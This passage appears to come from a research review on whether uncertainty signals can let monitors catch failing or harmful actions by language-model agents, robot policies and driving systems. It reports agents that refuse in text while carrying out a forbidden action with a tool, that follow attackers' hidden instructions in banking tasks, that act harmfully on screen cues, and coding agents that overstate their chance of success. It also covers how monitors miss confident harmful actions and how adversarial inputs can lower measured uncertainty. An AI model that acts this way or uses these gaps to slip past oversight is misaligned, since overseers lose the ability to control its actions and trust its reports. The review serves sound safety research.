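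Scoring only the action can also miss uncertainty that was resolved during the reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids action-token probabilities because a reasoning model's move is usually determined before the model writes it. It instead counts how often an agent makes each move over repeated runs on a grid. The tool calls that Kang and colleagues resampled varied more than such moves after the reasoning was complete, perhaps because a search query or a piece of code involves more choices.

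OpenVLA's tokens represent movements directly, so differences in wording don't explain its poor result. Two neighbouring tokens can produce almost the same movement, much as synonyms share a meaning, but when *SAFE* grouped ten sampled actions before computing entropy, the AUROC was only 0.51, barely above chance.

### One bad step can vanish in an average

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions. Nine have an entropy of 0.1 bits, and one has an entropy of 2 bits because the agent is choosing among four bank accounts for a payment, each with equal probability. The average is 0.29 bits. Another agent with an entropy of 0.3 bits at every step has a slightly higher average, although it never faces such an uncertain choice. If the first agent continues for another 40 steps at 0.1 bits, its average falls to about 0.14 bits, even though the payment is just as risky as before.

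Averaging can also hide uncertainty within a single action. If a function call has 40 tokens, 39 with a probability of 1 and one with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole call is 0.5, but the geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.98. Ye and colleagues found that usually fewer than five tokens in a real function call were noticeably uncertain. Averaging token scores gave an AUROC of 0.71 on their combined tasks, compared with 0.76 for the probability of the whole call. The average was also the most overconfident of the scores whose calibration they tested.

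Using the most uncertain step prevents this dilution, but the experiments do not show that it works everywhere. Grewal and colleagues took the highest uncertainty in each short window because averages had performed worse in an earlier driving study. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, using the highest token entropy instead of the average raised the AUROC on unseen tasks by only 0.03 to 0.04. When Bouchard and Chauhan scored GPT-4o-mini agents by their least confident turn, the AUROC was 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Taking the maximum can give too much weight to an irrelevant choice, as in the two-step example.

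Uncertainty can also change differently as successful and failed runs progress. Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty on telecom tasks fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones. In the *AlphaDiana* tests with the OpenCode harness, entropy in wrong runs peaked at about four tool calls. Among runs with six or more calls, however, correct runs had higher entropy than wrong ones, a reversal that a single average can hide.

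Comparing single calls with whole runs suggests that combining scores across steps is a large part of the problem for agents. The probability of a single function call had an average AUROC of 0.76. Bouchard and Chauhan averaged the corresponding score over turns on multi-turn tasks from the same family of benchmarks, and got AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the model. This was not a controlled comparison, because the models and tasks differed and longer tasks introduce other difficulties, such as misunderstandings with the user.

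A lane-keeping monitor has much less information to combine than a monitor for a language-model agent. It can compare the highest uncertainty in the last second with a threshold, because if the car is about to leave the track, the relevant mistake is probably recent. An agent may choose the wrong customer record at its second step and fail only at its thirtieth, after many routine actions with little uncertainty.

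## Does uncertainty predict harm, or only failure?

The evidence so far is mostly about failure. Uncertainty can warn of harm when a machine's errors are dangerous, as when a car steers off the road. It is a much weaker guide when most errors are harmless, or when a machine causes harm by doing exactly what someone asked. Bouchard and Chauhan caution that their results do not show whether acting on an uncertainty score would prevent a harmful action.

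### Confident or unsure, safe or unsafe

An action can be safe or unsafe at any level of confidence.

| | Driving | Robot arm | Language-model agent | Monitor that stops uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, safe | Follows its lane on an empty road | Puts a sponge in the sink | Looks up the order number a customer gave | Correctly does nothing |
| Unsure, safe | Could overtake a cyclist or wait, with room for either | Could pick up either of two identical cups | Could search either of two databases first | Stops it needlessly |
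| Unsure, unsafe | Drifts towards the verge on a snowy road | Reaches for a glass with a plan that keeps changing | Refunds one of two customers with the same name | Correctly stops it |
| Confident, unsafe | Drives on because it has not detected a pedestrian | Puts a metal bowl in a microwave and turns it on | Gives one customer's address to another who asked for it | Misses it |

A monitor that stops actions above an uncertainty threshold will block some safe actions the robot is unsure about and allow some unsafe ones it is confident about. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors. If the robot is less certain about the cups than about the microwave, any threshold strict enough to stop the unsafe microwave action will also stop the safe one with the cups. Adding up uncertainty over a run doesn't help either. Lin and colleagues point out that the sum of the step entropies, though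 well defined, is not an estimate of whether the run will succeed.

The confident but unsafe actions have different causes. The car wrongly judged that the road was clear, and a better-calibrated model might have been less sure. The agent that disclosed the address correctly understood what the customer wanted, so it would have had no reason to quit even if it had been instructed to quit when unsure, as in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025).

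### Weighting errors by their consequences

Some actions are harmful only if they go wrong. For these, a monitor can combine the probability of an error, p, with the harm the error would cause, c:

expected harm = p × c

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of error on each of two actions, a search that costs a cent to repeat and an irreversible payment of $5,000. The expected loss is a fifth of a cent for the search (0.2 × $0.01) and $1,000 for the payment (0.2 × $5,000). A monitor that uses only uncertainty treats the two alike. It would also rank the search above a $5,000 payment with a 1% chance of error, although the expected loss from that payment is $50.

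Expected harms can always be added over a run, whereas success probabilities can't simply be multiplied when errors are related. If each of two steps has a 50% chance of causing $100 of damage, the expected total is $100 whether the steps fail together or independently.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation. Each run had 20 actions. Overall, 58% of actions only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The monitor received noisy estimates of p and c. It could check an action, try a reversible one in a sandbox where mistakes do no damage, or ask a person to approve an irreversible one with serious consequences. Every ranking method had the same computing budget. A run counted as harmful if at least one action failed with a consequence of 0.45 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

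| How the monitor chose actions | Runs with a harmful side effect | Average harm per run | Successful runs | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
| Uncertainty, p | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Consequence, c | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Expected harm, p × c | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| Expected harm weighed against the cost of intervening | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |

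Ranking by expected harm led to far fewer harmful runs than ranking by uncertainty, but it sent nearly twice as many actions to a person for approval, and that person's time did not count towards the computing budget. The extra approvals probably explain only part of the gain, because CASEL's own rule (last row) needed only slightly more approvals than the uncertainty ranking and still halved the share of harmful runs.

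The interventions available made a large difference. When the monitor could only check actions, CASEL's rule left 15.53% of runs with a harmful side effect, compared with 19.25% for ranking by uncertainty.

Ranking by consequence alone produced the lowest share of harmful runs. Combining consequence with uncertainty reduced the average harm and let more runs succeed. But an operator who can use only one of the two estimates might do better to start with consequence, in the form of a list of dangerous tools.

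Zhang and colleagues assumed both the consequences and the effectiveness of the interventions. In their simulation, checking removes 58% of failures, the sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. When they halved the effectiveness of every intervention, the share of harmful runs rose to 21.0% under CASEL's rule and 24.3% under the uncertainty ranking. The methods stayed in the same order, but the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a real deployment.

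Weighting by consequence also fails when the monitor's estimate of the chance of error comes from a confident agent. Suppose a harmful disclosure has a consequence of 0.9, but the agent is so sure of it that the monitor estimates a 1% chance of error. The expected harm is then 0.009. A search with a 20% chance of error and a consequence of 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.01, so the monitor would check the search first.

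### Refusals and harmful answers in chat models

Some evidence suggests that models are less certain when they produce harmful output. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It compared the average token entropy of safe refusals with that of harmful answers.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers |
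|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

These differences are large. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the effect sizes would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76. Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to refusal training, which concentrates probability on a few standard refusals through repetition, while a jailbreak pushes the model towards less familiar text. They also rewarded models for low-entropy replies to unlabelled prompts, which raised the share of jailbreak attempts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%.

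However, a monitor has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, not from refusals. Refusals are usually formulaic and easy to predict, so even a recipe or a short story may have higher entropy than a refusal. The gap could therefore partly reflect the difference between refusing and answering.

### Does the pattern carry over to tool calls?

Any link between uncertainty and harm in a model's replies could carry over to its actions if safety training affected both in the same way, but often it does not. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests that the same models would refuse in a chat. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool. In such cases, a monitor that averaged entropy over the whole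 output could rate it as safe because the refusal was confident.

An agent may also have no reason to refuse a task until it sees the details. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and they carried out harmful actions when only the screen revealed the danger. When the user's instruction included an added sentence describing the hazard, general-purpose models acted harmfully in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. If an agent has not connected the details on the screen with its safety training, there may be no competing refusal to raise its entropy.

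The format of tool calls also reduces uncertainty. Ye and colleagues found that most tokens in a function call are nearly certain, so any difference in uncertainty between safe and harmful calls would have to appear in the few remaining tokens.

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring that difference. In its experiments, agents did banking tasks in which some of the material contained an attacker's hidden instructions. Runs in which an agent followed those instructions had higher entropy than normal runs, and the gap grew as the runs progressed. This is the best evidence that uncertainty could help detect agents' harmful actions.

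It is still weak evidence for using entropy as an alarm. Average entropy in the hijacked steps was only 0.03 to 0.37 nats (about 0.05 to 0.54 bits), depending on the model. The hijacked runs were also longer. The hidden text gave the model two conflicting instructions, and that conflict could raise entropy whether or not the resulting action was harmful. Zhu and colleagues do not report an AUROC for entropy, and no other published study appears to report one for distinguishing harmful from harmless agent actions.

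Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, report AUROCs for detecting errors in individual tool calls, but not for detecting harm. They tested three models on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with and without attacks meant to mislead the agent. Average token entropy detected incorrect calls about equally well without attacks (AUROC 0.72 to 0.80) and with them (0.71 to 0.82).

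The researchers counted any departure from the benchmark's correct call as an error, so a wrong date in a search counts as much as a payment to an attacker. A score can therefore have a high AUROC and still fail to flag the harmful calls. Suppose one error in ten is harmful, and every harmful call has lower entropy than every correct one. If entropy's AUROC for the harmless errors is 0.87, its overall AUROC is still 0.78.

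*ToolSafe* (2026), by contrast, found that the entropy of a Qwen2.5-14B agent without a safety monitor fell steadily during its runs, and attributes this to overconfidence in potentially harmful actions. But entropy can also fall because a longer context makes the next words easier to predict, and this analysis did not compare harmful runs with harmless ones.

### Why a deliberate harmful action can look certain

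The following argument comes from the definition of entropy, not from an experiment. Suppose an instruction tells an agent to pay an invoice into a particular account. The agent gives that payment a probability of 0.99 and one alternative a probability of 0.01, so its entropy is about 0.08 bits. If the account belongs to a thief instead of a supplier, but nothing the agent can see reveals this, the probabilities and every score computed from them stay the same. Disagreement among several models would not change either, because they all receive the same input in both cases.

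If the agent's input shows that the account belongs to a thief, safety training might raise the agent's entropy. A split of 60% for paying and 40% for refusing, for example, gives 0.97 bits. But the entropy could stay at 0.08 bits if the agent had no such training, mistakenly treated the payment as authorized, or had learned to pursue a goal that the theft would serve. High entropy would show that the model gives weight to competing actions, but not that one of them is harmful.

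### Predicting danger from the situation

A monitor can estimate danger without using the machine's confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a method with four steps:

1. An expert defines an unsafe state, such as leaving a stove on while the robot is out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The monitor then tracks the relevant conditions: whether the stove is on, where the robot is and how long it has been away.
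2. From recorded runs, the monitor counts how often each combination of conditions leads to another. In one example, a robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.
3. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of never reaching the unsafe state.
4. During a new run, it intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

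In symbols, the calculation in the third step is

P(safe from s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × P(safe from s′)

where s is the current state and the sum covers every possible next state s′. The probability is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for any state from which the unsafe one is unreachable. This lets the monitor respond to a sequence of actions that each look harmless. Leaving the kitchen to collect a parcel is safe in itself, and the robot may be quite certain about doing it, but the risk rises if the stove is on.

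For driving, the researchers tested the monitor in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It gave some warning before every collision or traffic violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. In three of them, the average was less than a second, which leaves little time to react. The longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

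The household tests used a GPT-4o-mini agent in a simulated home. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so the agent could choose a safer action.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
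| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5.

The method covers only the dangers that an expert has defined, and it assumes that the future depends only on the conditions it tracks. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, although they calculate that a statistical guarantee would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. In the driving tests, the monitor also relied on Apollo's perception, so both could miss the same pedestrian. The researchers did not compare the method with an uncertainty monitor, so it is unclear which would do better on the same runs.

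### Predicting the risk of a tool call

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The probe was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% for Gemma 3 27B.

Those figures are less impressive than they look because most calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. The macro-F1 score, which gives each risk level equal weight, was only 0.64 and 0.62. The probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, or about 70% for each. A version that used raw activations was more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%, but harder to interpret.

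The labels also came from keywords in the names of tools, not from observed harm. Sending an email counted as high-risk, whatever it said, and searching counted as low-risk. A lookup table could assign the same labels without error once the agent has written the call, so the probe's main advantage is that it warns earlier. On another benchmark, the probe's labels matched the assigned ones only 44% to 47% of the time, and the raw version's labels matched 52% to 53% of the time. In one trading task, the probe rated looking up account information as high-risk.

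A separate guard model can instead check each proposed call in context. The one in *ToolSafe* caught 89% to 97% of unsafe calls on three benchmarks. When it gave feedback to a Qwen2.5-14B agent, the success rate of attacks using hidden instructions fell from 86.5% to 7.0%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. General-purpose models were less reliable guards. GPT-4o caught 96% of unsafe calls on a benchmark of malicious user requests, but only 60% on one that included hidden instructions.

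A monitor that predicts danger can still confuse actions that look risky with actions that nobody authorised. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varied how risky the same tasks looked and whether the agent had permission. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. The experiment tested agents rather than monitors, but a monitor that judged actions by appearance would make the same mistake.

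An agent's internal states may help distinguish harm from mere failure. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses them to forecast unauthorised actions, with an AUROC of 0.94. The method flagged 84% to 98% of violations, but also 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions.

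## How do miscalibration and confident errors undermine a monitor?

Overconfidence can harm a monitor even when failures still score lower than successes, but rescaling the scores easily corrects this. The problem is harder to repair when some failures score as high as successes, because no threshold on that score can isolate them. A large gap between predicted and actual success does not show which problem is present.

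### Inflated confidence

The usual repair is Platt scaling. It takes runs with known outcomes, finds the two numbers α and β that fit them best, and replaces each confidence c with

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αc − β))

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 88% of the time, and 80% on tasks where it succeeds 12% of the time. With α = 40 and β = −34, Platt scaling turns 0.90 into 0.88 and 0.80 into 0.12. As long as α is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

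A monitor could work without the repair if its threshold were set at 85%. Problems arise when someone takes the stated figures at face value. A rule that calls a person whenever the stated chance of success is below 50% would never call anyone. Estimates of expected harm would also be wrong. If a failed task costs $1,000, a stated confidence of 80% implies an expected loss of $200, but the true expected loss is $880.

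### Failures that look like successes

Now suppose that 30% of failures have scores distributed exactly like those of successes, and that the monitor separates the other 70% perfectly. A threshold that flags 5% of successful runs will also flag 5% of these confident failures. The highest possible recall is therefore

0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 5% = 71.5%

The AUROC has a ceiling as well. A random failure from the 70% always outranks a random success, and a confident failure does so half the time:

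0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

| Share of failures that look like successes | Highest recall at 5% false alarms | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 71.5% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.75 |

A more sensitive threshold helps little. If 30% of failures have the same uncertainty scores as successful runs, a monitor that had to catch 90% of failures would also stop two-thirds of the successful runs. Rescaling the scores can't separate these failures from successes either, because runs with the same score will still have the same score afterwards. The monitor needs other information, such as a second sensor or the result of a test. Attackers can make the problem worse with inputs that lower a model's measured uncertainty.

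### Coding agents that overestimate their success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that often require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished patch. This agent could read the code but not run tests. In another version, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

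| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the task | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before any code existed ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made after reading the patch. The differences are well within the margin of error, but a plausible reason for them is that a patch can look right and still be wrong. In one case, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the task to 82% after it read a patch that later failed.

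Platt scaling easily corrected GPT's inflated after-task forecasts, cutting their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But their AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the corrected forecasts would mostly lie near the model's average success rate of 35% and give an operator little information about any particular patch. Gemini's forecasts were harder to use because they averaged 99% before the task, and afterwards nearly all were close to 100%, whether or not the patch worked.

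Confidence usually fell during a task. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. But it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last of these checks.

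Looking for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, which rescaling could have done at no extra cost. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on bad patches, but with 100 tasks this could be chance. In one case, the search exposed a confident error. An ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting agent read further, found that another part of the program would leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The patch failed. The extra reading more than doubled the average cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

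Comparing different models would not have solved the problem. The three models' pre-task forecasts all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

### When a stricter cutoff is enough

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) shows what an agent can gain by correcting inflated confidence alone. The researchers offered language models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract it accepted, a model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

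GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after seeing its own failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. Turning down contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the profit must have come from applying a stricter cutoff to the ranking already in its forecasts.

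Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to forecast their chance of success after every tool call on 499 longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved how well their forecasts ranked tasks by likelihood of success. It rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which later made the ranking worse. Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they progressed. Models with extra reasoning did no better than those without.

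Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, the opposite of the Sonnet result. They used different models and tasks, and had a separate agent assess the partial run and look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself. Both studies measured stated confidence, so neither shows how token entropy would have behaved.

### Search tools and code tools

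The type of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*The Confidence Dichotomy*, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and with tools after reinforcement learning to use them. They gave it web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

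| Questions | Tool | No tool | With tool | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that search results are noisy and may seem to support an answer without settling it, while a program gives a definite result that can expose a mistake.

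The code tool's advantage is only relative to search. After training, the model solved only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems and still averaged 87% confidence on the ones it got wrong. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The table covers only wrong answers, so it does not show whether confidence in correct answers moved by the same amount. If both moved equally, rescaling would be enough to correct the confidence scores.

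As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, q:

correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A correct answer always receives a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so an agent can't score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Among wrong answers, the most confident receive the lowest reward. Training with calibration rewards cut calibration error by up to 68%. It also raised the AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms, which no rescaling could have done.

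### Robot policies that are sure of the next movement

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four VLAs in the LIBERO simulator. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 runs each. They used the average probability of the policy's chosen action tokens, usually measured before the first movement, as their estimate of the chance of completing the task.

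The policy's training does not make these two quantities equal, but they were fairly close in several settings. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration was generally better on task sets where the robot succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern like this, perhaps because their tokens represent movements less directly.

Some of the agreement could come from a policy whose average confidence happens to match its average success rate, which would not help a monitor pick out the runs that fail. Zollo and Zemel checked for this and found that it explained only part of the pattern.

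In runs of OpenVLA, calibration improved until about the halfway point and then levelled off or got worse. Confidence also differed most between successful and failed runs at around that point. Late in a run, a policy can be confident in its next movement even though the task has become impossible. For example, if a robot has knocked over a wine bottle that it was meant to place on a rack, its policy may assign high probability to a particular movement of the empty gripper. Its token probabilities would then look much like those of a run that is going well.

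They proposed two remedies:

- **Rephrasing the instruction.** A language model writes 20 versions of an instruction, such as "lift the bowl" for "pick up the bowl". The monitor averages the policy's confidence over all of them, while the robot follows the original. For OpenVLA, this cut calibration error by up to about 40%. The gains for other models were smaller, and by two of the four measures MolmoAct got slightly worse.
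- **Scaling each part of the action separately.** OpenVLA and MolmoAct predict seven parts of a movement, including the gripper command and the rotation of the wrist. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between them. Fitting a separate α and β to each part cut the overall error by up to almost 20% compared with fitting one pair to the average.

Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, either remedy could change the ranking of the runs, because it changes what goes into the average. But Zollo and Zemel evaluated the remedies mainly by calibration, so it is unclear whether they help a monitor tell failures from successes. Temporal-difference calibration, which learns from how a run unfolds, did improve the ranking for some policies. All of Zollo and Zemel's runs were simulated, and most involved conditions close to the training data.

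### World models that imagine safety

Some robots check an action by predicting its consequences with a world model, a network that has learned how the robot's surroundings respond to its movements. A safety filter can then replace any action that the model predicts will end badly. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives in which a simulated car never entered a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into the zone, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive on.

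Their method, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as dangers in themselves:

1. Train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next imagined state from the current state and the proposed action.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree, leaving out the noise that each of them expects.
3. Use conformal prediction to set a limit that familiar runs rarely exceed.
4. Treat any imagined step above the limit as a failure, even if the result looks safe.
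5. Work out which states make a failure unavoidable, and learn actions that keep the robot away from them.
6. During operation, replace a proposed action if it would lead to one of those states.

The ensemble has to evaluate the whole step because the imagined result can look normal. In a test with the simulated car, a filter that checked only whether imagined states looked familiar detected 56% of unsafe states. Checking the state and action together raised this to 87%, and UNISafe's disagreement measure detected 95%.

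Seo and colleagues had a simulated arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Earlier filter that ignores uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of predictions | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| UNISafe, using its own disagreement measure | 20% | 72% | 8% |

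UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with no filter, and more runs succeeded. The variance-based version had slightly fewer failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. This is good evidence that disagreement can expose some of a world model's confident errors, but not all of them, because the model can also be wrong about familiar situations, where the ensemble's predictions are unlikely to differ.

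The learned escape actions can also cause trouble. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which proposes a competing filter, found in simulated tests with the same type of arm that UNISafe often drove the robot into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover.

### Pedestrians that a car fails to see

In driving, a confident error can begin with perception. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested the YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The paper's system, FAME, checks the detector's output against a written rule, which requires confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 metres.

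The detector broke this requirement in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and gave no warning in any of them. FAME caught 29 of the 31 failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

The failures were "silent" in that nothing in the car raised an alarm, but the detector's confidence had often changed. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, glare made a pedestrian vanish from the output for 12 frames. FAME caught both by following the detector's output over time, so the result supports watching confidence more closely at least as much as it supports ignoring it. The 29 out of 31 figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers defined failure by the same requirement that the monitor checked.

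FAME missed the two clearest cases of confident error. In both, the detector labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids calling a real pedestrian a statue. But a car on the road could apply that rule only if another source, such as a second sensor, identified the real pedestrians.

### What training does to entropy

Many language models go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that rewarding only correctness encourages confident guessing. A guess with a 1% chance of being right receives a small reward on average, while admitting ignorance receives none. If this training makes wrong answers look as certain as right ones, entropy will be less useful as a warning.

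*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training on Qwen3-8B's confidence. During training on mathematics, the model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its token probabilities still ranked correct answers above wrong ones almost as well as before, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.75 on average across five mathematics benchmarks. After similar training on programming, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79.

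A model rewarded only for correctness earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct solution or splits it between two. The reward therefore does nothing to preserve the spread, though it does not eliminate it either. Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that such a model will, at the optimum, put all its probability on one answer.

The effect also depends on where one measures entropy. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per mathematics question from models before and after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the final answers fell in every comparison. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, but average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. In other models both kinds of entropy fell. A model can thus vary its reasoning more while reaching the same answer more often. Its measured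 uncertainty would then fall if a monitor compared answers, but rise if the monitor used token entropy.

Three narrower findings suggest why the effect on monitoring is hard to predict:

- On mathematics problems, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed its probability. Almost all of the change was in the more uncertain half of the tokens.
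- *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that low-entropy tokens looked nearly the same in right and wrong answers. Only the uncertain tokens, about a quarter of the total, differed.
- *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token fell mostly on examples with high rewards.

Together, the first two findings mean that training changes the tokens a monitor relies on. The third is encouraging, because if entropy falls mainly where a model does well, successes and failures could become easier to tell apart.

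Training a model on human preferences can cause a more complete loss of signal. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from a model trained this way. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The entropy across groups is zero for each of these questions, so any score based on differences between the groups has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on them. Token entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

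The size of this effect depends heavily on the model and its training. In a smaller comparison, all sampled answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with Qwen3-14B, but for only 1.0% with the same model before this later training. The share was 5.5% for a Llama model and 0.5% for Tulu-3, whose developers used a different training recipe. A developer who relies on agreement between samples should therefore measure how often the samples differ at all.

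All of these experiments tested question answering rather than actions. The closest evidence for agents is Hathidara's experiment, in which reinforcement learning reversed the entropy signal in two of three environments. That training also rewarded accurate confidence, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewarding success. Comparable measurements for robot policies appear to be lacking.

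Developers may be able to keep a useful signal by training confidence separately. Ma and colleagues had their model state its confidence after each answer, and rewarded the answer and the confidence separately. Accuracy across the mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the AIME 2024 problems, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the separate reward also improved the AUROC on all three programming benchmarks.

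## Does an alarm threshold set in one setting hold in another?

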